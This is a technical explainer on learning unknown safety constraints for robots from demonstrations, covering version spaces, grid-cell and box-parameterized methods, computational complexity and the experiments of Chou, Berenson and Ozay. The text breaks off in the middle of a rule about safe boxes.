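# Inferring every constraint consistent with demonstrations in high dimensions

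## Keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations

Constraint inference is the problem of recovering an unknown limit on behavior from demonstrations that obey it. In robotics, an engineer can usually specify what a robot arm should minimize while carrying a cup of coffee, such as the length of its path, but it can be impractical to specify every limit the arm must respect, such as how far the cup may tilt. Constraint inference therefore takes the objective as known, unlike inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, which learn the objective from demonstrations and take the constraints as known.

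A few demonstrations are consistent with many constraints. A learner can pick one, such as the simplest, though it may be wrong. Or it can keep them all and label a state safe or unsafe only where they agree. These labels are always correct if the true constraint is among those kept. However, most states may remain unlabeled, and finding where infinitely many constraints agree may take too much computation. An evaluation of this approach should therefore consider separately whether the labels can be computed, how much of the space they cover, and which assumption their correctness depends on.

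### How safe behavior reveals unsafe behavior

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that obeys the unknown constraint and is optimal, or nearly so, for a known cost function. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this optimality to infer which trajectories are unsafe, meaning that they violate the unknown constraint. Suppose a trajectory has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration and satisfies the known dynamics, control limits, start and goal. It must violate the unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator could have used it and the demonstration would not be optimal. The learner can therefore obtain unsafe trajectories without anyone having to execute them.

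People rarely give optimal demonstrations. If a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum, any trajectory with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must still be unsafe. With δ = 0.1 and a demonstration of cost 11, trajectories with costs below 10 must be unsafe, while those between 10 and 11 may be safe. When δ is large, few trajectories can be identified as unsafe, so there is little to learn from.

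A safe demonstration shows that every state it passes through is safe, whereas an unsafe trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe, because a single state can violate a constraint that applies at each moment separately. Chou and colleagues quantify this difference for a space divided into cells, each of which may be safe or unsafe independently of the rest. Suppose an unsafe trajectory has a safe start, a safe end and ten cells of unknown status between them. It eliminates only the unsafe sets that contain none of the ten cells, which are one in 1,024 of the possibilities. A demonstration through the same ten cells eliminates all but one in 1,024. The remedy is to look for trajectories that do better than the demonstration on the task's objective but depart from it at as few states as possible, ideally one, since that state must then be the unsafe one.

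### The consistent set and its three regions

Constraint space is the space that contains the safe and unsafe sets, and a known function maps the robot's states and controls into it. Its dimension can differ from that of the robot's state. For example, an arm with seven joints may be constrained only in the tilt of its gripper. A point k in constraint space is called a constraint state, or a state for short.

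A parameterization is a formula g(k, θ) with a fixed number of unknown numbers θ that describes every constraint in some class. State k is safe under θ when g(k, θ) > 0 and unsafe when g(k, θ) ≤ 0. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, define the set F of all θ that meet two conditions: every state on every demonstration is safe under θ, and every unsafe trajectory has at least one state that is unsafe under θ. This is the consistent set, which machine learning calls the version space. It divides constraint space into three regions:

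```
guaranteed safe   =  ∩ over all θ in F of { k : g(k, θ) > 0 }
guaranteed unsafe =  ∩ over all θ in F of { k : g(k, θ) ≤ 0 }
undecided         =  every other state
```

If the true parameter belongs to F, each intersection includes the true constraint as one of its terms, so the guaranteed-safe region lies inside the true safe set and the guaranteed-unsafe region lies inside the true unsafe set. Coverage is how much of those true sets the regions contain. A learner that leaves every state undecided is sound but has no coverage.

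### One interval on a line

Suppose constraint space is a line and the unsafe set is a single interval [a, b], so θ = (a, b) and g(k, θ) = max(a − k, k − b). The learner knows that states 2 and 9 are safe and that 5 is unsafe. The interval must therefore contain 5 but not 2 or 9, so 2 < a ≤ 5 and 5 ≤ b < 9.

No state at or below 2 can be unsafe. An interval contains everything between any two of its points, so one that contained both 1 and 5 would also contain 2, which is safe. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) uses this property to measure how restricted intervals are. By the same argument, no state at or above 9 can be unsafe. Three labels therefore show that two infinite stretches of the line are safe, although the demonstrations visited almost none of the states in them. Only 5 is guaranteed unsafe, because the interval could be 5 alone. If a second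 label marks 6 as unsafe, every consistent interval contains both 5 and 6, so all of [5, 6] is guaranteed unsafe. The states between 2 and 5 and between 6 and 9 stay undecided.

An unsafe trajectory provides weaker evidence. Suppose states 2 and 9 are safe as before, and a trajectory through 5 and 7 is unsafe, so at least one of those two states is unsafe but we don't know which. The outer stretches are still guaranteed safe. But the guaranteed-unsafe region is empty, because the intervals [5, 5] and [7, 7] both fit and have no point in common. The consistent set is also no longer convex. It contains (5, 5) and (7, 7) but not their midpoint (6, 6), since the interval [6, 6] contains neither 5 nor 7. This nonconvexity arises because the interval must contain 5 or 7, and it causes most of the computational difficulty.

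### A query is a consistency check with one more label

One can draw the set of consistent constraints in one dimension but not in six or twelve, and one can't list its members when there are infinitely many. Chou and colleagues instead use a check that decides whether any constraint in the class fits the data. To classify a state k, they add the label "k is unsafe" to the data and run the check. If no constraint fits, every constraint consistent with the original data makes k safe, so k is guaranteed safe. They then replace the label with "k is safe" and run the check again. If no constraint fits, k is guaranteed unsafe. If both checks find a constraint, the two constraints disagree about k, so k is undecided.

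With 2 and 9 safe and 5 and 6 unsafe, three queries come out like this:

| State | An interval that makes it unsafe | An interval that makes it safe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, since it would contain 2 | [5, 6] | guaranteed safe |
| 4 | [4, 6] | [5, 6] | undecided |
| 5.5 | [5, 6] | none, since 5.5 lies between 5 and 6 | guaranteed unsafe |

The learner should first check whether any constraint fits the original data, before adding a label to any state. If none does, the check fails whether a state is labeled safe or unsafe, so every state is reported as both guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe.

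Each query checks only one state, but a continuous space has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues therefore use a minimization to find the smallest distance from k at which some consistent constraint permits a safe state. Every state closer to k than that is guaranteed unsafe. For k = 5.5, this distance is 0.5, so a single minimization recovers the whole interval [5, 6].

### Version spaces

The idea of keeping every consistent hypothesis is older than its use in robotics. In 1982, Tom Mitchell proposed representing the set of all such hypotheses, called the version space, by two boundary sets. S contains the most specific consistent hypotheses, and G contains the most general. If the hypothesis is an unsafe set, S holds the smallest sets that fit and G the largest. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* proves that, wherever S and G are well defined,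 the version space consists of exactly the hypotheses that lie between a member of S and a member of G. Its running example is learning on which days a friend enjoys a water sport. Four labeled days reduce 973 possible rules to six. A fifth day, unlike any of the four, can still be classified definitively because all six rules agree on it.

According to the chapter, the guarantee requires correct labels and a true concept that belongs to the class. A single wrong label removes the true concept from the version space. With enough further data, the version space may become empty, which exposes the mistake. The same can happen when the class is too narrow, but in either case it may take a while. Suppose the unsafe set on the line has a second piece, [10, 11]. The learner that assumes one interval wrongly reports 10 as guaranteed safe, and none of its labels contradicts the report.

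Boundary sets turned out to be an awkward way to store a version space. In the interval example, G is empty, because any closed interval that misses 2 and 9 can be made slightly larger and still miss them. In other cases G has members, but it can be very large. *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989) restates Haussler's 1988 result that, for rules that are conjunctions of conditions on single objects, S never holds more than one hypothesis but G can grow exponentially with the number of examples. The same growth occurs with boxes, because a box can exclude a safe state by stopping short of it along any one of several axes. If each of m safe states can be excluded along either of two axes, and no two states share an axis, there are 2^m largest boxes, which is more than a million for twenty safe states.

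Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, kept S but replaced G with a plain list of the negative examples, which was enough for polynomial running time on such conjunctions. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped both sets. They kept only the data and answered questions with consistency checks, as the robotics work did two decades later. Their fuller account, *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (2004), shows that tractable reasoning with a version space is possible if and only if there is an efficient algorithm for the consistency problem, which is to find one member of the consistent set or prove that there is none. The size of the set is therefore not in itself an obstacle. This result made reasoning tractable for more classes, including halfspaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary.

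### When blame falls on a trajectory

Checking whether a single box fits is easy when each state is individually labeled safe or unsafe. Haussler's 1986 algorithm builds the smallest box containing all the unsafe states by taking their smallest and largest values along each axis, then checks whether any safe state lies inside it. If one does, no box fits. The running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of dimensions.

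The consistency check becomes hard when labels apply to whole trajectories. Haussler's 1989 paper shows that it is NP-complete when each example contains two objects instead of one and a positive label means that at least one of them satisfies the rule, without indicating which. A fast algorithm for the check would therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly, and no algorithm is known that does. The proof needs only rules about one object, and it carries over to boxes and unsafe trajectories as follows (the translation is derived here).

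A logical formula with n variables can be encoded as demonstrations so that a consistent box exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The space has 2n axes, one for each variable and one for its negation. The state with 1 on every axis is labeled unsafe, so the box must contain it. A variable or negation counts as true if the box excludes 0 on its axis. Each variable gets an unsafe trajectory with two states, one with 0 on the variable's axis and the other with 0 on the negation's axis, and 1 everywhere else. The box must contain at least one of the two, so a variable and its negation cannot both be true. Each clause gets a safe state with 0 on the axes that the clause mentions and 1 elsewhere. The box must exclude this state, so at least one variable or negation in the clause is true.

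This is a worst case, and a real robot's demonstrations may never produce labels that make the problem this hard. It also depends on the dimension growing. In a fixed dimension d, any consistent box can shrink until each of its 2d faces touches a state on an unsafe trajectory, so M such states leave at most M^(2d) boxes to test. This bound is polynomial in M, but 100 states in six dimensions still give up to 10^24 boxes.

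### Two tools

In practice, a mixed-integer programming solver does the check without listing every box. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here mostly 0 or 1. Chou and colleagues assign a 0-1 variable to each state of an unsafe trajectory, with 1 meaning that the state is unsafe, and require the variables along the trajectory to sum to at least 1. The big-M formulation lets each variable switch the matching inequalities on or off. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the answer is exact up to numerical tolerance, but if it runs out of time without an answer, the state has to stay undecided.

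Hit-and-run sampling is a random walk that draws points from a set by moving a random distance along random lines inside it. In the limit, the points spread uniformly over the set. The robotics papers use it to find trajectories with a lower objective value, and the 2019 paper also proposes it for drawing parameters from the consistent set. Two samples that classify a state differently prove that the state is undecided, but samples that all agree don't prove that the whole consistent set agrees. On the line with 2 and 9 safe and 5 unsafe, state 2.1 is undecided, yet only one in thirty of the consistent unsafe intervals contains it. There is about a 50% chance that twenty independent uniform draws would all classify it as safe.

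### Four things that can grow

"High-dimensional" is a loose description of a constraint because it can refer to several quantities, which cause different problems as they grow. The dimension of constraint space matters most for methods that divide the space into cells, since ten cells per axis make a million cells in six dimensions. A parameterization describes the constraint with parameters instead of cells, and the number of parameters depends on the shape as well as the dimension. In six dimensions, an axis-aligned box has 12 parameters and a general ellipsoid has 27.

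Allowing more separate pieces in the unsafe set multiplies the number of parameters and weakens what the data imply. If the unsafe set on the line can be two intervals instead of one, the same labels (2 and 9 safe, 5 and 6 unsafe) guarantee nothing beyond the four labeled points. State 1 is no longer guaranteed safe, because one small interval can cover 5 and 6 while the other lies anywhere that avoids 2 and 9. State 5.5 is no longer guaranteed unsafe, because [5, 5] and [6, 6] together fit the labels.

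A new label can only remove constraints from the consistent set, so within a fixed class the guaranteed regions never shrink as demonstrations arrive. But each unsafe trajectory also enlarges the solver's search, because it adds a choice of which state to treat as unsafe. Ten such trajectories with five candidate states each allow 5^10, or 9,765,625, ways to choose one state per trajectory, and the solver has to rule out all of them, singly or in bulk, before it can report that nothing fits.

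## Grid cells that assume no shape for the constraint

A learner can avoid assuming any shape for the unsafe set by dividing constraint space into cells and letting any combination of them be unsafe. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues does this. It samples trajectories with lower cost than the demonstrations, records which cells each one visits, and looks for cells that are unsafe in every combination consistent with the demonstrations.

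### Sampling cheaper trajectories

A demonstration usually has far too many lower-cost alternatives to list, so Chou and colleagues draw some of them with hit-and-run sampling. They treat a whole trajectory as a point, with one coordinate for each component of each state and control. The sampler starts at the demonstration and moves along random lines, staying within the part of each line where trajectories have a lower cost than the demonstration and satisfy the known constraints.

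With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the cheaper trajectories form an ellipsoid, and the ends of the stretch solve a quadratic equation. A random move usually breaks the dynamics, though, because the new states no longer follow from the new controls. Chou and colleagues repair this with a matrix D that replaces each state with the one that the preceding state and control would produce. Each multiplication by D makes one more state correct, so T − 1 multiplications repair a trajectory ξ of T states. The sampler therefore draws from the ellipsoid

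```
(D^(T−1) ξ)ᵀ V (D^(T−1) ξ)  ≤  cost of the demonstration
```

where the matrix V holds the weights of the cost. It discards trajectories whose controls exceed the limits, and a large penalty for missing the goal keeps the rest within a small tolerance of it.

For other convex cost functions, a numerical search replaces the quadratic equation. If the set of lower-cost trajectories isn't convex, the line can cross it in several separate stretches. In that case, the sampler tries a random step within some range and, if the result is invalid, shortens the range and tries again. The samples still converge to a uniform distribution, but more slowly. Sampling is also slow when the set is thin, because the walk can take only tiny steps. Highly constrained dynamics tend to produce thin sets.

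If slow sampling produces a poor sample, more cells stay undecided, but the labels are still correct because a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration is unsafe however the sampler found it.

### Moving one state at a time

Chou and colleagues resample a short piece of the demonstration, called a sub-trajectory, and hold the rest fixed. They do this to find unsafe trajectories that differ from the demonstration at only one or a few states.

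As an example worked out for this report, suppose a point moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps, and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The straight route has a cost of 2, while the demonstration goes through (1, 1) and has a cost of 4. A route whose middle state is at distance r from the midpoint (1, 0) has a cost of 2 + 2r², which is lower than the demonstration's whenever r < 1. If the control limits allow these steps, this single demonstration shows that every state inside the disc of radius 1 around the midpoint is unsafe.

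The sampler can work on a piece of the trajectory in isolation only if lowering the piece's cost always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as it does when costs add up over time, such as path length. Working on pieces also reduces the number of coordinates to sample. But the dynamics may not allow a piece to be very short. A car with a limited turning circle often can't shift one state without shifting its neighbors, so the piece has to be longer, and more of its states could be the ones that violate the constraint.

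### One variable and one feasibility problem per cell

Each cell z gets a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The consistency check is an integer program with no objective:

```
find       O(z) ∈ {0, 1} for every cell z
such that  Σ O(z) = 0  over the cells of each demonstration
           Σ O(z) ≥ 1  over the cells of each unsafe trajectory
```

To test a cell, Chou and colleagues force its variable to 0 and use the solver to check whether any assignment still fits. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. They repeat this for every cell that no demonstration has visited. A grid of G cells therefore requires at most G separate problems, which can be solved in parallel.

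### Twenty-five cells and four demonstrations

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe set. A path may step to any of the eight neighboring cells, and its cost is its length. Before any demonstration there are 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible unsafe sets. They counted how many remain after each of four demonstrations, first using only the safe cells and then adding every cheaper path:

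| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe cells | Sets that also fit the unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The following layout reproduces all eight counts (the reconstruction is made here). The U is the central 3 by 3 block without its top middle cell, which forms a notch. In the picture, dots are demonstrated cells, X marks a guaranteed-unsafe cell, and question marks are the cells that stay undecided after four demonstrations:

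```
.  .  .  .  .
.  X  .  X  .
.  X  ?  X  .
.  X  ?  X  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The first demonstration starts in the notch and goes around the left of the U to the middle of the bottom row. It visits seven cells, which leaves 2^18 possible sets of unsafe cells. The demonstration has length 7.24, but a path that cuts through only the top left cell of the U and then rejoins the demonstration has length 5.83, so that cell must be unsafe. Similar shortcuts show that the other two cells on the left side are also unsafe.

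The second demonstration starts above the notch and goes around the right, which settles the three cells on that side. Only the four corners and the two middle cells of the U are still undetermined. The third and fourth demonstrations run straight along the left and right edges. No path is shorter than a straight line, so they yield no unsafe trajectories, but they show that the corners are safe. Each of these demonstrations settles two corners that could have been either safe or unsafe, so each divides the number of consistent constraints by four.

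The straight path down from the notch crosses both middle cells of the U, so at least one of them is unsafe. There are 2^2 = 4 ways to label the two cells safe or unsafe, and the path rules out only the one in which both are safe, so three sets remain.

No further demonstration can separate the two cells. The upper one borders only one cell outside the U, the notch, so a path through it and no other cell of the U would have to enter and leave through the notch. The lower one borders three cells of the bottom row, and stepping up into it takes longer than walking along that row. Chou and colleagues also report that no task has a better trajectory through just one of the two. The final answer is therefore correct but incomplete, identifying six of the eight unsafe cells.

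### A query without an integer program

An unsafe trajectory settles a cell when the trajectory has no other open cell, and this same rule answers every query on a grid. The short proof is derived here.

Let V be the set of demonstrated cells. For each unsafe trajectory j, let U_j be the set of cells it visits outside V. A set A of unsafe cells is consistent when it contains no cell of V and at least one cell of every U_j. Adding an undemonstrated cell to a consistent set keeps it consistent. So if any consistent set exists, the largest candidate, the set of all cells outside V, is also consistent. That set is inconsistent only if some U_j is empty, meaning that unsafe trajectory j visits only demonstrated cells.

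A cell z outside V could be safe if this largest candidate still meets every U_j after z is removed. This fails only if some U_j contains z and nothing else, and then every smaller set without z fails too. A cell is therefore guaranteed unsafe exactly when it is the only undemonstrated cell on some unsafe trajectory. Every cell outside V could be unsafe, because the largest candidate contains it, so only demonstrated cells are guaranteed safe.

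The learner can answer all queries in one pass through the data. It counts the undemonstrated cells on each unsafe trajectory and, if there is only one, marks that cell unsafe. For 300,000 trajectories of 20 states each, this takes six million lookups and no solver. The argument also applies to other lists whose items can be switched on independently, such as the candidate constraints in constraint programming.

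Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, the journal version of the work, observe that learning that one cell is safe can imply that another is unsafe, but learning that a cell is unsafe never implies that another is safe. If an unsafe trajectory has two cells of unknown status and a new demonstration visits one of them, that cell is safe and the other must be unsafe. If one of the two is instead found to be unsafe, that is enough to explain why the trajectory is unsafe, so the status of the other remains unknown.

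### Counting the sets and choosing the smallest

Other questions about the same data are much harder. If every unsafe trajectory has exactly two undemonstrated cells, we can draw each cell as a dot and each trajectory as a line between its two cells. A consistent unsafe set is then a set of dots that touches every line, known in graph theory as a vertex cover. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, and counting all vertex covers is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With more than two undemonstrated cells per trajectory, finding the smallest consistent set becomes the minimum hitting set problem, which includes vertex cover as a special case. These are worst cases for arbitrary collections of cells, and the problems may be easier for the paths of a real robot.

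A learner that only has to output guaranteed labels needs neither answer. On the 5 by 5 grid, the smallest consistent sets have seven cells, and each treats one truly unsafe cell as safe, so choosing one of them as a single best guess would be a mistake.

Chou and colleagues offer a different way to choose one set, adding an objective that penalizes differences between neighboring cells so that the solver returns the smoothest set that fits the demonstrations. This helps when unsafe regions are smooth, but they note that it gives up the guarantee.

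Treating prior knowledge as a strict requirement preserves the guarantee if the knowledge is right, but it can remove the shortcut. For example, if the learner knows that at most ten cells are unsafe, the largest candidate may no longer be allowed. Even checking whether any set fits then means deciding whether a hitting set of at most ten cells exists. This is NP-hard when the permitted number of cells grows with the problem. Queries on a plain grid are therefore easy because the learner assumes nothing about the constraint's shape or size.

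### Experiments and running times

In practice, most of the time went into sampling. Chou and colleagues ran everything in MATLAB on a four-core 2017 laptop:

| Experiment | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Constraint recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped set, point that moves freely | 300,000 | 11.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Two polygons, point with momentum | 150,000 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
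| Polygon, car with limited turning | 10,000 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| Human driving in a simulator | 10,000 | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| Limit on terrain slope | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 4 minutes |

The sampler drew about 435 trajectories per second for the freely moving point but only 1.4 for the car around the polygon. The car's dynamics are nonlinear and leave it much less freedom to deviate from a demonstration. The dimension of the state doesn't explain the slowdown, since the car's position and heading have three dimensions, fewer than the four of the point with momentum.

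With the smoothness objective, the solver recovered the U-shaped set without error, but the guaranteed-unsafe cells covered much less of it. Along the U's long straight edges, every shorter path that enters the region has more than one state inside it, so each path shows only that at least one of several cells is unsafe.

Chou and colleagues couldn't assume that the human driving demonstrations were optimal. If a demonstration had cost c, they treated trajectories with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe and lowered the probability of being unsafe linearly to zero between 0.9c and c. The variables could then take any value between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the probability that a cell is unsafe. This experiment had the largest error, which they expected because some trajectories may be mislabeled.

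In the slope experiment, a car drove through hilly terrain and would slip wherever the slope reached 0.05. Chou and colleagues put the grid on the slope itself instead of on the map, which reduced the constraint space to one axis. A single demonstration was then enough to recover the limit exactly, but this required knowing beforehand that the constraint depended on slope.

The journal version adds a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning. In a small grid world, one demonstration takes a detour around a row of unsafe cells. A learner that explains the detour by penalizing those cells can choose penalties just large enough to make the detour the better path. From a new start, where the safe detour is longer, the planned path crosses the unsafe cells because the penalty no longer outweighs the extra distance. The grid method marks the same cells as guaranteed unsafe from the same demonstration,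 and the labels hold for any start and goal.

### Why only an outer shell is learnable

More demonstrations won't necessarily reveal the whole unsafe set. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most Δx in one time step, every state that can be learned to be guaranteed unsafe lies within Δx of the unsafe set's boundary, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

The proof follows the same logic as the single-cell rule. The learner can be certain that a particular state on an unsafe trajectory is unsafe only if the learner knows that all the others are safe. The states just before and after that state are therefore safe, and each is at most Δx away. The boundary lies between safe and unsafe states, so the unsafe state is within Δx of the boundary. Δx shrinks to zero with the time step, so for continuous trajectories only the boundary itself is learnable.

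For a square unsafe set with sides of 10 and steps of at most 1, the shell is everything outside the inner 8 by 8 square, or 36% of the area. For a six-dimensional cube with the same side length, the shell is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%, of the volume (both figures are calculated here). The theorem is less restrictive in high dimensions because a larger share of the set lies near its boundary.

It gives only an upper limit, however. How much of the shell the learner can learn about depends on the cost function. With path length as the cost, a straight demonstration provides no information about unsafe states. On the 5 by 5 grid, the learner can't classify either undecided cell, even though both lie in the shell. The learner can learn even less if the dynamics allow few alternatives to the demonstrated motion.

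### When cells or time steps are too coarse

The theorem applies to individual states, but the method labels whole cells. This is valid only if the grid is aligned with the unsafe set, meaning no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. Suppose a cell covers the interval from 0 to 1 and the unsafe set begins at 0.9. If an unsafe trajectory has its only undemonstrated state at 0.95, the learner labels the entire cell as guaranteed unsafe, including the safe states below 0.9.

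For discrete-time systems, the 2018 paper instead requires the unsafe set to be at least Δx thick. This doesn't prevent the error in the example, since a thick set can also begin partway through a cell. The journal version replaces this requirement with grid alignment. It states that, without alignment, the labels stay within the unsafe set padded by R*, the radius of the smallest ball that can hold any cell. This bound appears too small by a factor of two (the correction is derived here). In the example, R* is 0.5, but the safe end of the cell is 0.9 from the unsafe set. Padding by the full diameter of a cell is enough, because the cell contains at least one truly unsafe state and every other point in the cell is within one diameter of that state.

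Continuous motion adds another source of error. The learner records a trajectory only at certain times, so the trajectory may cross an unsafe cell between two recorded states. If all the recorded states lie in demonstrated cells except one, which lies in a safe cell that no demonstration has visited, the learner wrongly marks that cell as unsafe. Recording at least one state in every cell that the trajectory passes through prevents this error. This is easier with larger cells, but larger cells are less likely to line up with the unsafe set.

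If both conditions fail, Chou and colleagues add a second padding distance, D*, the greatest distance between two states on the same unsafe piece. In the car experiment, D* + R* was 8.2, and their plots show a map about 8 units wide, so the bound excludes almost nothing. The actual errors were smaller, with two cells wrongly labeled near one corner of the unsafe set, and they describe the bound as quite conservative.

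A later demonstration can expose such an error by passing through a cell that the learner has labeled unsafe. No set then fits the data, and Chou and colleagues restore consistency by deleting the unsafe trajectory that causes the conflict. The learner may therefore have to withdraw a guaranteed label when time steps are coarse, but never when the data are exact.

### From 400 cells to 64 million

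A grid with 20 cells per axis has 400 cells in two dimensions, 8,000 in three and 64 million in six. Solving one feasibility problem per cell soon becomes impractical, which is why Chou and colleagues call the grid the method's largest shortcoming.

The single-cell rule removes much of this computation because the learner only has to store the cells that some trajectory visits, but coverage remains a problem. The learner can prove at most one cell unsafe from each unsafe trajectory, so the largest sample in the experiments, 300,000 trajectories, could identify at most 0.47% of 64 million cells, or 4.7% of the unsafe set if a tenth of the cells were truly unsafe. Even fewer cells can be proved safe, because a demonstration with 100 recorded states can establish at most 100 of them.

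Coarser cells would improve these percentages but would straddle the constraint's boundary more often. The learner has to assume something about the constraint's shape, for example by parameterizing it, to classify cells that no trajectory has visited.

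## A single box that limits a robot arm in six dimensions

A robot arm that brings someone a cup of coffee must keep the cup nearly level and its hand away from the person. Both limits apply to the hand's pose, which has three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. In 2019, Chou and colleagues replaced the grid with the assumption that each of these six values has a lower and an upper limit that don't depend on the other five. The safe poses then form a six-dimensional box, and the learner has to find 12 limits instead of labeling 64 million cells.

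### The arm and its demonstrations

The arm was a simulated Kuka with seven joints. In the main test, the true box was 1.02 by 1.4 by 1.02 units in position and allowed 1.5 degrees of tilt either way in two of the angles (the journal version gives 3 degrees). The third angle could take any value, so only 10 of the 12 bounds restricted the arm, but the learner still searched for all 12.

An optimizer computed seven demonstrations of six states each, minimizing the sum of squared joint movements. Without the position limit, the motion with the smallest sum would be an arc that leaves the box, so the demonstrations reach the limit. Chou and colleagues chose them to be informative about the constraint, and arbitrary tasks would probably reveal less.

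A person recorded five more demonstrations by moving a virtual arm with handheld controllers, inside a slightly different box that allowed about 7 degrees of tilt. Because people's demonstrations aren't optimal, the learner used only trajectories whose cost was less than 0.9 times the demonstration's. These trajectories are certain to be unsafe if each demonstration's cost is at most about 11% above the optimum.

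For each short piece of a demonstration, the hit-and-run sampler drew 250,000 cheaper alternatives, and the learner kept 500 of them.

### Inequalities that can be switched off

A safe pose satisfies all 12 inequalities. An unsafe trajectory needs only one violation, by any of its states at any of the box's 12 faces. A solver can't take "at least one of these" directly, because it expects a list of inequalities that must all hold. The big-M formulation gives each alternative a 0-1 variable that works as a switch. For a safe box, the program looks like this (adapted here from the version that Chou and colleagues print for an unsafe polytope):

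```
find       limits l_i, u_i for each axis i, and switches a, b ∈ {0, 1}
such that  l_i ≤ k_i ≤ u_i           for every demonstrated state k
           k_i > u_i − M(1 − a)      for every state k on an unsafe trajectory
           k_i < l_i + M(1 − b)      for every state k on an unsafe trajectory
           Σ (a + b) ≥ 1             over the states and axes of each unsafe trajectory
```

Each state on an unsafe trajectory has its own a and b for every axis. If a = 1, the term with M disappears and the state must lie above the upper limit. If a = 0, the state only has to exceed u_i − M, which it always does when M is large enough.

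The guarantee fails if M is too small. Suppose M = 1 and a state on an unsafe trajectory has x = −0.51. Even with its switch off, the inequality requires u < 0.49, which rules out the true limit of 0.51. Chou and colleagues prove that the labels are correct if M exceeds the largest amount by which any recorded state could violate a switched-off inequality. Here the positions and their limits lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and the angles between −π and π, so M = 7 is enough.

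If the box is the unsafe set, each demonstrated state needs 12 switches, because it must lie beyond at least one of the 12 faces. Each state on an unsafe trajectory needs only one, which turns on all 12 inequalities together. In either case, the number of switches grows in proportion to the data, and Chou and colleagues call this the method's main shortcoming. Their next method, in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), uses local optimality conditions instead.

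### From a single state to a region

The program checks one pose at a time, but a planner needs whole regions. The minimization from the first section, which finds the nearest state that some consistent constraint permits, works for any parameterization. Chou and colleagues measure distance as the largest difference along any axis, so each run gives a cube of guaranteed-unsafe states around the query state. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" gives guaranteed-safe cubes. Repeating the minimization for many query states builds up a region.

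However, cubes fit the arm's safe box poorly. The box is at least 1.02 units long in each position coordinate but only about 0.05 radians wide in two of the angles, and a cube inside it can't be wider than the box's narrowest side. Unless the axes are rescaled first, even the largest cube covers less than a millionth of the box, by this report's calculation.

The guaranteed-safe region can be found faster when the safe set is a box. Any intersection of boxes is a box or empty, so the guaranteed-safe region is also a box. Binary searches from a known safe pose, in both directions along each axis, find where the region ends. This takes 12 searches in six dimensions, and 2d in d dimensions.

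The guaranteed-unsafe region is usually more complicated, because it is whatever lies outside every consistent box. Chou and colleagues approximate it with another 12 line searches, each of which finds the farthest point from the safe pose that any consistent box reaches along that line. They draw a box through these 12 points and label everything outside it unsafe. The labels are correct, but the method can miss guaranteed-unsafe states near the box's corners.

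### Results

The experiments took minutes to hours of sampling and seconds of solving:

| Test | Unknown box | Demonstrations | Sampling time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, computed motions | safe, 6 dimensions | 7 | 12.5 minutes | about 2 seconds |
| Arm, human motions | safe, 6 dimensions | 5 | 9 minutes | about 2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | safe, 3 dimensions | 2 | 8.5 minutes | 12 seconds |
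| Pushed block | unsafe, 2 dimensions | 2 | 2 hours per demonstration | about 1 second |

For the computed arm motions, every pose in the guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe regions had the right label. Chou and colleagues plot coverage after each demonstration. After the seventh, the guaranteed-safe region matched the true safe box exactly, and the guaranteed-unsafe region filled the true unsafe set except for a small gap in one of the tilt angles.

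The human motions gave a slightly worse result. The guaranteed-unsafe region included some safe poses, partly because exactly how far the person was from optimal was unknown, and partly because the learner sampled a continuous motion at only ten moments. Most of the error was in the unrestricted angle, and that error shrank sharply when the fifth demonstration moved the angle close to both ends of its range.

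A neural network trained on the same trajectories was less accurate, and its accuracy sometimes fell when another demonstration was added. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network finding a single constraint that roughly fits the data. The comparison favors their method, though, because they scored the network only on states that their method guaranteed to be safe or unsafe, and ignored its predictions elsewhere. The network was also small, with one recurrent layer of about 20 units.

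The quadrotor test shows that the dimension of the robot's state matters less than the dimension of the constraint. The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, but the unknown box limits only its three angular velocities. Two demonstrations of 25 states each were enough to recover both regions exactly. The quadrotor's dynamics leave little freedom to deviate from a demonstration, so the sampler found fewer unsafe trajectories and the network did worse than on the arm.

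In the block-pushing test, a simulated arm pushed a block around an unsafe box. There was no formula for how the block moves, so every candidate trajectory had to run through the simulator, which explains the two hours. The arm controls the block only indirectly, so the sampler also couldn't change just a few states in a trajectory, and each unsafe trajectory contained many states that might be unsafe. The box assumption was still enough to classify every decided state correctly.

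### Why a safe box is easy in any dimension

The arm problem doesn't need a mixed-integer solver, because the following rule (derived here) answers every query exactly. Let D be the set of all demonstrated states, and let box(D) be the smallest box that contains them, which runs from the smallest to the largest demonstrated value on each axis.

```
k is guaranteed safe    if box(D) contains k
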